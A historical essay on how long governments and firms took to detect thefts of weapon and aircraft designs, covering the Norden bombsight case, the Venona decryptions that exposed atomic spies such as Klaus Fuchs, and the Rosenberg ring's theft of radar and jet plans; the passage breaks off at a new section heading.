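# How long victims took to discover the theft of weapon and aircraft designs

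## How the delay between a theft and its discovery is measured

Spies who target weapon and aircraft programmes want the designs, meaning the drawings, specifications, test data and, in recent decades, computer files that would help a rival build the same thing or learn how to defeat it. The cases with a usable public record run from the atomic bomb of the 1940s to the F-35 fighter. In many of them, the owner of the design learned of the theft years later and from the thief's side, through a decrypted cable, a defector or an informant. The delay between a theft and its discovery is one of the few things outsiders can measure about counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. Developers of artificial intelligence now have a similar worry about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone with a copy can run the model.

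### Why nobody misses a copied design

Owners notice most thefts because something is missing. A spy who wants a design can copy the drawing and put it back, so the next person to open the safe finds it in its folder. Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of the owner's systems, also leaves the original file in place.

One example is the Norden bombsight, which was among the most secret devices the United States had before the Second World War. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston, describes it as an analogue computer that calculated a bomb's trajectory from altitude, airspeed and crosswind and released the bomb. Hermann Lang, a draftsman who had come from Germany in 1927, worked as an inspector in the New York plant of the company that made the bombsight.

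The company had split manufacturing among teams, some at other firms, so that no team knew what the others were doing. According to the Norden Retirees Club's *A Norden Bombsight Spy Story*, an undated account that gives no sources, Lang's duties included handing out drawings to these teams and keeping them in a safe overnight if the teams needed them again the next day. On such nights he took some home, traced them at the kitchen table while his wife and daughter slept, and returned them in the morning. Splitting up the work kept most employees from seeing the whole bombsight, but it didn't restrict Lang, who handled the teams' drawings.

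The tracing was riskier to handle than the original because it had to travel. Nikolaus Ritter, head of air intelligence in the Abwehr (German military intelligence), came to New York in October 1937 to meet Lang and had to deal with a drawing too large to hide easily. He put it inside a cane-umbrella and offered it to a steward from the liner *Bremen* who worked as a courier. The steward refused because he had walked through customs without an umbrella and did not want to walk back with one. He returned the next day with an umbrella of his own, faking a limp to explain why he was carrying it in sunny weather. If the story is true, a customs officer was the only American well placed to notice anything, and he would have seen a man with a limp leaning on an umbrella.

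The FBI's *Duquesne Spy Ring*, the bureau's history of the case, reports that Lang visited Germany in 1938, conferred with the military authorities and reconstructed the plans from memory. This broadly fits the retirees' club's account, in which the Germans built a first model that failed because Lang had not been able to get every drawing, and Ritter then invited him over to help.

### The five dates

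Five dates are enough to describe any such case:

1. First transfer: stolen material first passes to the thief's side.
2. First indication: the earliest evidence of the theft comes into the victim's hands, whether or not anyone understands it.
3. Recognition: the victim concludes that somebody has stolen designs.
4. Identification: the victim can name the thief, or the route by which the material left.
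5. Disclosure: the theft becomes public.

The detection lag is the time from the first transfer of stolen designs to the victim's recognition of the theft. Other intervals are just as easy to compute, and a statement like "it took them ten years to find out" can refer to nearly any of them.

The choice of dates changes both the length of the delay and what it measures. Between first transfer and first indication, the victim has no evidence, so a long gap means that the spy was careful or that nobody was looking. Between first indication and recognition, the victim has evidence on file but nobody has understood it, which is a different failure with different remedies. A long gap between recognition and identification means that the victim knows designs are leaking but cannot stop the leak.

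The time from recognition to disclosure mostly measures secrecy. Governments keep quiet about a theft they know of to protect a source, to go on watching the spy, and sometimes no doubt to avoid embarrassment. Counting from first transfer to disclosure therefore overstates the delay in discovery, because it includes the time when the victim knew of the theft but kept it secret. This measure is tempting because those are often the two dates a historian can find most easily.

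The lag for each stolen item starts when that item is taken. If a spy works for ten years, the date of his first transfer sets the lag for the earliest item only, and a drawing he copied a week before his arrest has a lag of about a week. Detection lag also differs from dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects him, because an intruder may look around for months before copying a file. Researchers can measure the lag only for thefts that somebody discovered, a distortion that statisticians call right truncation.

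### The Lang case, date by date

The FBI's history dates Lang's dealings with the German military to 1938 but gives no month. Accounts from the German side start earlier. The retirees' club says unidentified drawings from the Norden plant reached Hamburg in September 1937, in a routine shipment of documents, with a note that their source was eager to meet an envoy. Ritter's memoir, which Shaffer (2019) reviewed in *Cover Name* for a CIA journal, also connects the designs with a 1937 mission.

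Neither source is strong evidence. Shaffer reports doubts about Ritter's accuracy, chiefly about those of his agents whom the enemy had turned, and accounts of the payment differ. Ritter wrote that Lang accepted no money, the retirees' club says Ritter gave Lang $1,500, and The Engines of Our Ingenuity says Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, gave Lang $3,000. September 1937 still looks like the better date, because Ritter was there and the FBI had to work backwards from what it could establish in 1940. For the same reason, a victim's own records will tend to date a theft too late.

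The first indication came through William Sebold, a naturalised American who had gone back to Germany in 1939 to visit his family. The Abwehr pressed him into service, and he agreed because he feared for his relatives. He then told American consular officials what had happened, which warned Washington that a German agent was on his way. The FBI places this conversation in Cologne, while *The First Victory* (Batvinis, 2020), an account by a retired FBI agent turned historian, places it in Genoa. Sebold does not mention the bombsight at that stage in either version.

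He landed in New York on 8 February 1940 and spent two days telling the FBI about his orders, which included contacting four people, one of them Lang. The agents found the story hard to believe, since it made little sense to send out a reluctant spy and give him the names of other spies.

Recognition followed within weeks. Sebold, now a double agent whom the Germans believed to be theirs, won the confidence of all four and established that they worked for the Abwehr. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, confirmed to President Roosevelt that Germany had had the secrets of the bombsight since 1938. Batvinis does not give the day. Identification had come first, since the FBI had Lang's name before it knew what he had done, so the five dates need not fall in the order of the list.

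This recognition may have been incomplete. On 4 May 1940, about three months after Sebold landed, the inventor Carl Norden boarded a ship for Italy, and Hoover sent an agent along as his bodyguard at a few hours' notice. Sam Foxworth, who ran the FBI's New York office, helped to arrange the escort. *Old Man Dynamite* (Batvinis, 2014) attributes it to a fear that the Germans, the Italians or even the British might kidnap Norden and force the details out of him.

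Guarding the inventor was a strange precaution when Germany already had the secret. Perhaps Hoover thought that the Germans held only part of the design, so that what the inventor knew was still worth protecting. Or perhaps Hoover reported to Roosevelt later than Batvinis's account suggests. Foxworth also reported that neither the Army nor the Navy had any designs of the sight that "would be worth anything at all", and the bodyguard learned that the only plans on paper were incomplete blueprints in a bank deposit box. There must have been other drawings if Lang was fetching working drawings for the assembly teams. Officials who knew so little about which drawings existed would not have noticed that someone had copied them.

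Recognition of the theft was also limited to a few people. The Shapell Manuscript Foundation's *Roosevelt Responds To Woodring Amidst The Intense Congressional Interest In Woodring's Resignation* quotes Senator Gerald Nye speaking in the summer of 1940 of a bombsight that the government had for months told every senator was under the strictest secrecy. When the victim is a state, the measurement therefore has to specify whose recognition counts. The sensible choice is the first responsible body to conclude that a theft occurred, here the FBI, even if the legislature still believes otherwise.

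Disclosure is surprisingly hard to date for such a famous trial. The FBI began its arrests on 29 June 1941. *Seven Admit They Spied Against U.S* (1941), published in The Pittsburgh Press the next day, named Lang among the suspects and suggested that agents had kept the ring from getting much of value, but the FBI would neither confirm nor deny that he had worked for Norden. An Associated Press report in the Henderson Daily Dispatch (1941) described him as an inspector of the bombsight. Readers of either paper would have gathered that a spy had got near the bombsight, but neither paper reported that Germany had obtained the design years before.

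The theft came out in court that September. Prosecutors accused Lang of selling details of the design, according to Time. On 24 September Sebold testified that Lang had often given him information about the sight to forward to Germany, according to *Spy Trial* (1941) in the Evening Post, a New Zealand newspaper. The jury convicted Lang in December, and he received 18 years. The Norwalk Historical Society's *A Legendary Military Secret* says he still maintained his innocence when the United States deported him in 1950.

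| Date | Lang case | Months after first transfer, if September 1937 | Months after first transfer, if some time in 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transfer | September 1937 or 1938 | 0 | 0 |
| First indication | 8 February 1940 | 29 | 13 to 25 |
| Identification | 8 February 1940, confirmed within weeks | 29 | 13 to 25 |
| Recognition | About March 1940 | About 30 | About 14 to 26 |
| Disclosure | 24 September 1941 | 48 | 33 to 45 |

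The detection lag was about two and a half years by the German dating, and between one year and a little over two by the FBI's. Counting to disclosure instead gives four years. The FBI deliberately let the extra year and a half pass because an early arrest would have ended its operation. It ran a radio station on Long Island in Sebold's name for 16 months, sent more than 300 messages to Germany and received 200, and filmed the spies who came to his office. Lang kept handing over material during this time, though what he gave to Sebold went to the FBI first.

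### How victims find out

Victims learn of a theft through their own monitoring, an informant or defector, the thief's intercepted messages, an unrelated search, or the appearance of a copied product. How they discover it largely determines how long the delay is and what they know about the theft by then.

Monitoring covers guards, sign-out sheets, border checks and, today, network alarms. It is the only one of the five whose speed depends mostly on the victim. It is weak against a man like Lang, who had permission to handle every drawing he took. The United States government did no better than the company, and made him a citizen in 1939, after he had given the Germans the plans. The FBI's *Spies Caught, Spies Lost, Lessons Learned* (2007) acknowledges that the bureau was unprepared for espionage cases in 1938, when three German spies went to prison and four times as many got away.

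Even that partial success depended on an informant, a captured spy named Guenther Rumrich who exposed his own ring. Informants and defectors can help the victim recognize the theft and identify the spy at almost the same time, as Sebold did. The most valuable is usually the defector in place, an official who secretly works for the other side while keeping his post, because he can keep supplying documents rather than relying on memory. But the victim can't control when an informant comes forward. Sebold did so because the Abwehr had chosen and threatened the wrong man, not because of security at the Norden plant. With a more willing courier, the FBI might have waited much longer to learn of the theft.

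A search for another purpose can uncover a theft by chance. When customs officers in New York arrested a ship's steward named Heinrich Eilers in June 1940, he was carrying 20 letters to people across Europe and some books on magnesium and aluminium alloys, which another member of Lang's ring had sent him. The case gives an idea of how such a discovery could happen, although it was not entirely by chance because the FBI was already watching the ring.

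A copied product usually reveals a theft late, because the thief has to build it and the victim then has to see it. According to the retirees' club, American troops found a hidden factory in the Tyrolean Alps in 1945 whose product turned out to be a copy of the Norden sight. Without Sebold, that might have been the first sign of the theft, more than seven years after the first drawings reached Hamburg. There might also have been no sign at all. The Engines of Our Ingenuity holds that Germany never used the device because it had committed itself to dive-bombing. If a thief never uses a stolen design, the victim has nothing to recognise.

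Intercepted messages can reveal a theft much sooner, and they are good evidence because the thief is writing to his own side. The questions that Hamburg radioed to the FBI's station on Long Island showed American officials what Germany did not yet know. But a message that proves a theft may contain very little about who committed it. Intelligence services use cover names for agents in their own messages, and Lang's was "Paul". Anyone reading the Abwehr's mail in the autumn of 1937 could have learned that Paul was delivering drawings from the Norden plant, but would still have had to search the whole factory for him.

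## The atomic bomb spies and the decrypted Soviet cables

After the Second World War, American codebreakers began to read telegrams in which Soviet intelligence officers in New York told Moscow about their sources inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The telegrams used cover names, so the Americans had to work out who the sources were, as anyone reading the Abwehr's mail would have had to do with "Paul". The effort to read the telegrams lasted from 1943 to 1980. Historians call it Venona, after a codeword that officials stamped on the translations.

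The decrypted Venona telegrams exposed several of the atomic spies and make their cases unusually easy to date. Each telegram bears the date it was sent, and American and British files record roughly when someone understood it.

### How the codebreakers read the telegrams

Soviet intelligence stations in the United States sent most of their stolen documents home by diplomatic pouch and important messages as enciphered telegrams over commercial lines. The US Army had been collecting copies of the telegrams since 1939, according to *Venona*, a volume of documents that Benson and Warner (1996) edited for two American intelligence agencies. Work on them began on 1 February 1943, when Gene Grabeel, until recently a schoolteacher, started sorting them at Arlington Hall, the army's codebreaking centre in Virginia. Colonel Carter Clarke, who ordered the work, was not looking for spies but seems to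 have worried that Moscow would make a separate peace with Germany.

A Soviet clerk preparing a message first looked up the four-digit code number for each word or phrase in a codebook. He then added random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet that only he and the receiver had copies of. He added digit by digit without carrying, so if the code number was 3815 and the pad gave 9462, he sent 2277. Anyone who intercepted 2277 could learn nothing from it, because any code number could have produced it with a suitable set of random digits. The protection was perfect as long as nobody used the same page of random digits twice.

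In early 1942 the KGB, the Soviet civilian intelligence service (it had other names at the time), printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages of random digits and bound them into different pads. Nobody knows why, though the Soviet state was under great strain that winter. Suppose a second clerk used the same page to encipher the code number 6040 and sent 5402. Subtracting the second telegram from the first, again digit by digit, gives 7875. Subtracting 6040 from the first clerk's code number, 3815, gives the same result, because the random digits cancel out. An analyst who works out the code numbers in one message can then calculate those in the other.

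Richard Hallock, an army lieutenant and former archaeologist, found evidence of the duplicates in autumn 1943 while studying telegrams from Soviet trade offices, most of them about American war supplies. Finding them in the KGB's own telegrams took another year. On 1 May 1944 the KGB changed the way its clerks indicated where in the pad a message started, and the new method exposed the page numbers. Benson and Warner suspect that Moscow ordered the change to reassure senior officials, after Lauchlin Currie, a White House aide, apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a code. If so, Currie's tip ended up helping the Americans. In November 1944 Cecil Phillips and his colleagues at Arlington Hall solved the new indicator and found hundreds of KGB pad pages with duplicates in the trade telegrams.

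After removing the random digits, the analysts had code numbers but no codebook. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, began to rebuild the book in the second half of 1946. The NSA, the codebreaking agency that later absorbed Arlington Hall, says in its history of Venona that he worked by analysis alone, and that a captured codebook first helped in 1953, with older messages. Late in 1946 Gardner solved the "spell table", the part of the book that clerks used to spell out English words letter by letter, so names were among the first things he could read. On 20 December 1946 he broke into a telegram from December 1944 that listed leading scientists of the Manhattan Project.

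Investigators were slow to use this. Arlington Hall's normal reports could not even paraphrase the telegrams without revealing the source, so in the summer of 1947 Gardner wrote a special report for a handful of senior officers. Clarke told the FBI a few weeks later, in September 1947 according to the NSA's chronology. Benson and Warner give the year as 1948, but they also say that the FBI agent Robert Lamphere was sharing the liaison work by the spring of 1948, so the NSA's date must be right. The FBI sent a list of some 200 Soviet cover names, few of which appeared in the telegrams. Lamphere took on the liaison full-time in October 1948, 22 months after Gardner had read the list of scientists.

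Lamphere and Gardner then compared the messages with FBI files and tested one candidate after another for each cover name. A few were easy to identify, such as FROST, the KGB's name for the film producer Boris Morros, because *moroz* is Russian for frost. Sometimes an officer gave a recruit's real name in a telegram before Moscow had assigned him a cover name. More often the investigators had to look for the one person who matched all the incidental details in the messages, such as a journey or a relative.

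### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled from the Nazis to Britain in 1933. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, another German-born physicist, recruited him for the British bomb project. Kassimeris and Price (2023) recount in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* that MI5, the British security service, had concerns about Fuchs's politics, but he received clearance after Peierls vouched for him. They add that officials cleared many scientists with communist sympathies whom they would have refused in peacetime.

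Late that year Fuchs got in touch with an exiled German communist, Jürgen Kuczynski, and offered to give the Russians information about the project. According to *Klaus Fuchs*, MI5's short history of the case, he then passed research to a contact in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. From 1942 he handed secret documents to another GRU agent, Ursula Beurton, at meetings in Banbury. In 1943 he went to the United States with a British team, where he met a courier he knew only as "Raymond". He moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, in August 1944. By 10 April 1945 Moscow was telling New York that his information on the bomb, including how to set it off with explosives, was of great value.

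After the war Fuchs took a senior post at Harwell, the British atomic research establishment. Henry Arnold, its security officer, distrusted foreign-born scientists and reported concerns about Fuchs to MI5 in late 1946. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947 and also opened Peierls's letters. It found nothing because Fuchs happened to have stopped meeting the Soviets during that period. He later resumed spying.

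Between 1947 and 1949, the codebreakers read Soviet telegrams about an agent called REST, whom the KGB renamed CHARLES in October 1944. In 1949 MI5 learned that REST had belonged to the British research team in the United States and had passed documents to the Soviets in 1944. It soon had two main suspects, Fuchs and Peierls.

Peierls was a plausible candidate. Dombey (2010), in *A review of Atomic*, points out that very few people knew in detail about critical mass, the separation of uranium and the implosion of plutonium. Peierls was one of them, and his wife was Russian. (Dombey knew the couple well and has defended them in print.)

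Two telegrams implicated Fuchs. In the first, of 15 June 1944, a Soviet officer mentioned receiving a report numbered MSN-12 from REST. The British scientists in New York wrote the MSN reports, and Fuchs had written that one, but a colleague could have passed on his own copy. The second telegram, of 16 November 1944, said that CHARLES was at "Camp 2", which meant Los Alamos, and that he had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister. Fuchs had made an official visit to a laboratory in Chicago late that year, while Peierls had stayed at Los Alamos. Dombey thinks the trip put the identification beyond reasonable doubt.

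Sources disagree about when in 1949 investigators identified Fuchs as CHARLES. MI5 dates its interception of his letters and telephone calls from July. A memorandum of 22 August 1950 from the Armed Forces Security Agency, which had taken over the codebreaking, gives August (AFSA 1950). The memorandum survives in a transcription published by the Rosenberg Fund for Children. Kassimeris and Price cite an MI5 file entry of 9 August for the point when MI5 had its two suspects. Benson and Warner put the identification in September, as does Dombey. Notes on a KGB file indicate that it had happened by late September, when Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was secretly a Soviet agent, knew that the authorities believed CHARLES was Fuchs.

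Most of these dates fit if the investigators had two suspects in August and settled on one in September. The July date is harder to explain, though MI5 may have started opening letters on a vaguer suspicion. This explanation would put recognition in August and identification in September.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that same August. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* places the decisive decryption a few weeks after the test, although the entry of 9 August suggests that the inquiry was already well advanced. The test may have made the inquiry more urgent, but MI5 could not have identified Fuchs from it, since it gave no evidence of which of two physicists had flown to Chicago.

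MI5 now knew who the spy was but had no evidence it could use in court, since the telegrams were too secret and the telephone taps had produced nothing. It needed a confession, and gave the job of getting one to William Skardon, a former Special Branch policeman. Skardon had an excuse to meet Fuchs, who had told the authorities at Harwell that his father had accepted a post at Leipzig, in communist East Germany, and that this might be a security problem. Skardon spent several months gaining his confidence and confronted him in December 1949. Fuchs denied spying but confessed the next month, on 24 January 1950 according to the website of the American television science series NOVA. News of his arrest came out on 3 February. He pleaded guilty at a 90-minute trial on 1 March and received the maximum sentence of 14 years.

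Fuchs's espionage went undetected for about seven and a half years, counting from the first papers he gave to the GRU. His theft of material on the explosive method, which he supplied after moving to Los Alamos, went undetected for between four and five years. The telegram about MSN-12 dates from June 1944, when the army was already collecting Soviet traffic, so Arlington Hall probably had encrypted evidence against Fuchs for five years without being able to read it.

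### The other spies at Los Alamos

Confessions exposed spies much faster than decryption did. Fuchs's statements, with help from his sister and details in the telegrams, led the FBI to Harry Gold, the Soviet agent known as "Raymond", whom it arrested in Philadelphia on 22 May 1950. Lamphere had suspected since February that the agent with the cover name CALIBRE was an enlisted man at Los Alamos. Gold's information helped lead the FBI to David Greenglass, who had been a soldier there. Greenglass confessed on 15 June, less than five months after Fuchs, and implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, whose ring mostly stole other kinds of designs.

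Theodore Hall should have been the easiest of the spies to identify, because a Soviet officer in New York spelled out his name in a telegram on 12 November 1944. The officer did not yet have a cover name for him. He reported that Hall, a 19-year-old Harvard graduate and the son of a furrier, had handed over a report on Los Alamos and named its key personnel. But the telegram was encrypted, and Gardner did not translate it until 1949 or 1950. By then the army had had it in its files for at least four years.

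The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he was not prosecuted. According to the AFSA memorandum, the FBI could not yet arrest Hall or Saville Sax, the friend who had encouraged him, because it had no sign of their activities outside the messages. Both men were then at the University of Chicago. Fuchs had been in much the same position until he confessed. Hall worked on biophysics at Cambridge from 1962, and the public learned about him in July 1995, when the American government began to release the translations.

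By then, retired KGB officers had confused the record with memoirs, published in the early 1990s, about an atomic spy at Los Alamos called "Perseus", whose description did not fit Hall. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, regard Perseus as a deliberate invention to protect Hall, who was still alive. The side that stole the secrets can apparently still try to prevent a spy's identification 50 years after the theft.

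Klehr and Haynes also pieced together the case of a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, who was discovered without the help of Venona. The army posted Seborer, an engineer, to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium, and then to Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. He later worked on sonar for the US Navy. In 1949 his commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk, but a review board overturned the recommendation. The reviewers knew about his communist associations but had no hint of espionage. In July 1951 Seborer sailed for France with his brother Stuart and two relatives, and the following year all four disappeared into East Germany.

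The FBI got its first lead on Oscar Seborer from Jack Childs, an informant who carried messages and money for the American Communist Party. In November 1954 Childs went to Toronto with Isidore Needleman, a communist lawyer who had worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. There he heard a Canadian party official ask Needleman how to spell "Seborer". Childs reported it and kept asking. In September 1955 Needleman told him that Oscar had been in New Mexico, and said he would not draw him a diagram. Two months later Needleman listed the four names on a piece of paper, wrote beside Oscar's that he had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", and burned the paper.

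The FBI first checked whether it could be blamed for missing the case, and concluded in a memorandum that it was "not vulnerable". It then had to investigate secretly, because if agents questioned the brothers' acquaintances, word would reach Needleman, who would wonder how the FBI knew and might suspect Childs. The bureau used an anxious letter from the mother-in-law's niece as a pretext for a few low-key interviews. Childs and his brother went on informing until 1980. The FBI released the relevant pages in 2011, among tens of thousands of others, but apparently nobody noticed them until Klehr and Haynes wrote about the case in 2019, 64 years after the FBI had discovered it.

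The start date is much less certain. Needleman was boasting or worrying aloud rather than testifying, and nobody knows exactly what Seborer supplied. In a 1947 message, KGB headquarters described a group that was almost certainly his as hardly used for espionage. Klehr and Haynes suspect that he had worked for the GRU before the KGB took over. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. The notes could have come from Seborer or from George Koval, another GRU agent. If they came from Seborer, the FBI had its first evidence of his spying ten years before the conversation in Toronto, but had nothing to connect it to him.

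### Alan Nunn May and the defector in Ottawa

The British physicist Alan Nunn May spied for a much shorter time than any of the Los Alamos spies. He was working at the reactor project at Chalk River in Canada when he offered the Soviets his help in early 1945. He gave his contact about a milligram of slightly enriched uranium oxide and a tenth of a milligram of uranium-233, another material that can sustain a chain reaction. His theft was smaller than the others, because he had no contact with weapon information, according to the official historians of the British programme quoted by Dombey.

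On 5 September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk in the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with readable copies of GRU messages, so no codebreaking was necessary. One message identified Nunn May, who confessed in February 1946 and received a ten-year prison sentence in May.

Nunn May and Fuchs each confessed four or five months after the authorities identified them. Almost all the difference in timing between the two cases arose before identification. Gouzenko took papers that were at most months old from the office that received Nunn May's material, and the people he gave them to could read them the same day.

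He could not do this for the whole of the Manhattan Project. Gouzenko told the Canadians that the Soviets had penetrated it, and his revelations prompted the review of foreign-born scientists in which MI5 watched Fuchs and found nothing. Western governments therefore knew of thefts from the bomb project from September 1945, but took another four years to recognise the most damaging one.

| | Fuchs | Greenglass | Hall | Seborer | Nunn May |
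|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transfer | Late 1941 or 1942 | Late 1944 or 1945 | By November 1944 | Probably 1944 to 1946 | Early 1945 |
| First indication | June 1944, in an unread telegram | 1944, in unread telegrams | November 1944, in an unread telegram | November 1954, possibly 1944 | September 1945 |
| Recognition | August 1949 | By February 1950 | 1949 or 1950 | Autumn 1955 | September 1945 |
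| Identification | September 1949 | June 1950 | 1949 or 1950 | Autumn 1955 | September 1945 |
| Disclosure | February 1950 | 1950 | July 1995 | 2019 | 1946 |
| Detection lag | About 7½ years | About 5 years | 4 to 6 years | 9 to 11 years | Under 9 months |

### Keeping the source secret

Gouzenko's evidence was also easier to publish. The Soviets knew he had gone and could work out what he had taken, so Canada had little to protect by keeping it secret. The Canadian government published an official account in July 1946, less than a year after he defected.

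The American authorities treated Venona differently, starting with their first arrest based on it. In March 1949 the FBI caught Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, with documents it had routed through her office as bait. Lamphere testified at her trial that she had come under suspicion because of a confidential informant that was not a wiretap. The informant was a decrypted telegram. An appeal court overturned both her convictions. After that, prosecutors built each case from evidence they could show in public, and they could not prosecute people such as Hall, against whom they had no such evidence.

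Secrecy also kept parts of the government from learning about the espionage. The CIA did not receive its first translations until 1953. Benson and Warner found no definite evidence that anyone ever briefed President Truman on Venona, and in his 1956 memoirs he praised the security agencies for keeping the country "almost totally free of sabotage and espionage during the war". By then the FBI, part of the executive branch Truman had led, had known for years that this was wrong. His position resembled that of the senators who still thought the Norden bombsight was secret in 1940.

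Moscow was better informed because two of its agents had access to the work. In 1945 William Weisband, a Russian-speaking linguist, joined the section at Arlington Hall that worked on Soviet messages. He was popular and moved freely around the building, and Gardner said Weisband watched him extract the list of atomic scientists from the telegram of December 1944. Philby arrived in Washington as a liaison officer in autumn 1949 and regularly received translations and summaries. The Soviets could not take back the telegrams the army already had, but in October 1949 they began warning American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee through Mexico. Morris and Lona Cohen, who were KGB couriers and agents, vanished from New York in June 1950.

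Weisband's exposure took about five years and came indirectly from the telegrams he had compromised. In spring 1950, the FBI identified the Soviet agent cover-named NEEDLE as Jones Orin York, an aircraft worker. When the FBI questioned York that April, he named Weisband as his Soviet handler in 1941 and 1942. The AFSA suspended Weisband in May. He denied espionage and was never charged with it, but he went to prison for a year for failing to appear before a grand jury.

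After Philby and Weisband had told Moscow about the programme, it is hard to see whom the secrecy was still protecting it from. Benson and Warner defend the secrecy as "not illogical", because the Korean War had begun and commanders would not have wanted to give up any advantage in codebreaking, even one that Moscow knew about. This defence has some merit, since an open trial would have confirmed how much the Americans could read, and which messages, while a spy's report leaves some doubt. But the secrecy also did great harm, because Hall stayed free and Americans argued for 45 years about the guilt of people whose cover names a few officials had already matched to real names.

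The release of the cables in 1995 let outsiders try to identify the remaining cover names, and some guessed badly. In May 1999 an article in *The Spectator* revived the old suspicion of Peierls, who had died four years earlier. It relied on telegrams about an agent called FOGEL, later PERS, who had supplied plans of a Manhattan Project plant in June 1944. Dombey and a colleague replied that nothing in the telegrams connected this agent with the British mission. They also pointed out that Peierls's wife could not have been another agent, TINA, because she was at Los Alamos in the summer of 1945, when TINA was in London.

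TINA's identity came out that September. Melita Norwood admitted that Soviet intelligence had recruited her while she worked at the British Association on Non-Ferrous Metals, which was involved in procuring uranium, and Dombey wrote to *The Times* to identify her as TINA. She was exposed at least 54 years after she began spying. PERS was identified ten years later, in 2009, when notes that a Russian researcher had copied from KGB files became public. The notes showed that PERS was Russell McNutt, an American engineer who had worked on water coolers for Oak Ridge and later became a vice-president of Gulf Oil.

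## The Rosenberg ring's theft of radar, fuze and jet designs

In 1941 the FBI opened a file on Julius Rosenberg, the leader of the New York ring. By March 1944 it knew that he and two of his best sources were communists, but it did not identify them as spies until 1950. Investigators hunting the atomic spies, by contrast, usually started with a cover name and had to find the person behind it.

Rosenberg was an engineer who recruited other engineers, most of them friends from the communist student movement at City College of New York. The United States executed him in 1953. The long argument over the atomic secrets he got from his brother-in-law, Greenglass, has drawn attention away from the much larger quantity of other material the ring stole. *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates* (Usdin, 2005), an article in a CIA journal, is the fullest short account of that material and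 concentrates on two members of the ring, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant.

### What the ring took

Barr and Sarant worked for Western Electric, which made radar for the armed forces. Their fairly junior posts helped them. A senior scientist usually knew one or two projects in detail and worked under tight security, while an engineer planning mass production had to understand all the components and how they fitted together. The company encouraged such engineers to study other weapons too, and one of Barr's supervisors later told the FBI that the men in his department "had complete freedom of the plant". Splitting up the work had failed to stop Hermann Lang for much the same reason. The designs within Barr and Sarant's reach included the Norden bombsight, which Lang had given to Germany some years earlier.

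They photographed documents in a flat in Morton Street, Greenwich Village. Alexander Feklisov, one of their KGB handlers, put their wartime output at more than 9,000 pages on over 100 weapons programmes. It included plans for the SCR-584, a microwave radar, and the M-9, a computer that used radar data to predict a target's position and aim guns at it. Rosenberg himself gave Feklisov a proximity fuze, wrapped as a present, at Christmas 1944. The device sets off a shell when it comes near its target. The whole ring delivered over 20,000 pages, plus the 12,000-page design manual for the P-80, the first American jet fighter.

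These totals come from the memoirs of a retired KGB officer describing his own success, so they may be too high. A decrypted telegram confirms a small part of them. In December 1944 the KGB's New York office told Moscow that Sarant had handed over 17 drawings of the AN/APQ-7, an airborne radar. Soviet factories were also mass-producing copies of the SCR-584 by 1949, too late for the copies to give much warning of the theft.

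### Seven years of warnings

Barr joined the Army Signal Corps laboratories in July 1940, and Rosenberg followed two months later. Sometime in 1941 they began passing secrets to Jacob Golos, a veteran Soviet agent. The Justice Department had indicted Golos in March 1940 for failing to register as a foreign agent, and the attorney general had publicly called him a Russian spy. He pleaded guilty and paid a $500 fine. The FBI watched him for a while and then stopped, and he was able to meet Rosenberg in person.

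In spring 1941 the FBI gave the army a dossier on Rosenberg. His wife, Ethel, had signed a petition to nominate a communist for the New York City Council, and the couple had shared a flat with open members of the Communist Party. The army tried to dismiss him, but he denied any sympathy for communism so dramatically that a civil service panel believed him.

Similar petitions led the FBI to Barr's former roommate, who lost his job at the Signal Corps. In December 1941 they led it to Barr. The army fired him on 23 February 1942 and put him on a list of people it would not employ. More than 100 colleagues signed petitions supporting him, though many crossed out their names when they learned he was a communist.

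Barr had given the KGB little by then, but losing his job led him to one that made him a much better source. Within two weeks he applied to Western Electric, claiming that he had left the Signal Corps to look for something better. The company did not check with the Signal Corps, one of its main customers. Less than a month after his dismissal he was working on secret airborne radar. FBI headquarters was worried enough to ask its New York office about putting him on a detention list, but the office replied with letters and made no inquiries. The New York office suspended the case in July 1942 without finding out where he worked.

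In March 1944 the FBI obtained the Communist Party's membership records for New York County, probably by burglary. The records listed the addresses and party aliases of Rosenberg, Barr and Sarant. The army took another 11 months to dismiss Rosenberg. According to Usdin, the ring handed over the SCR-584 plans, the fuze and the P-80 manual after the FBI had these records.

Rosenberg blamed his dismissal on antisemitism and almost immediately found a job at Emerson Radio, the company from which he had stolen the fuze. Evidently nobody there had noticed the theft. Soviet intelligence assumed the FBI would be watching him, so it isolated him from its other agents, but neither the FBI nor the army followed up on him.

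Barr got one more classified job, on missile defence at Sperry Gyroscope, in October 1946. Eight months later a Sperry security official asked the FBI about a clearance for him. The bureau quickly found his dismissal by the army and the party records, but spent months interviewing neighbours and looking through his bank accounts before it reported to Sperry, which fired him in October 1947. Barr had listed Julius Rosenberg as one of three references on his job application, but agents interviewed only the other two.

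The authorities treated all this as a question of loyalty because their procedures were designed only to establish whether a man was a communist. They could decide that from a signature on a petition, and if they decided he was, they dismissed him. That closed the case, and nobody had to find out which documents he had seen or whether he had copied them. The programme also aimed to remove communists from government posts, so a man forced out of an army laboratory could end up at a contractor's plant where he saw more.

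None of these warnings was evidence of theft, since membership in the Communist Party does not show that someone stole designs. The first indication of theft was probably a KGB telegram of 5 May 1944 that gave Sarant's real name as a recruit, but it sat unread in the army's files, like the one that named Theodore Hall.

### The papers in von Kármán's safe

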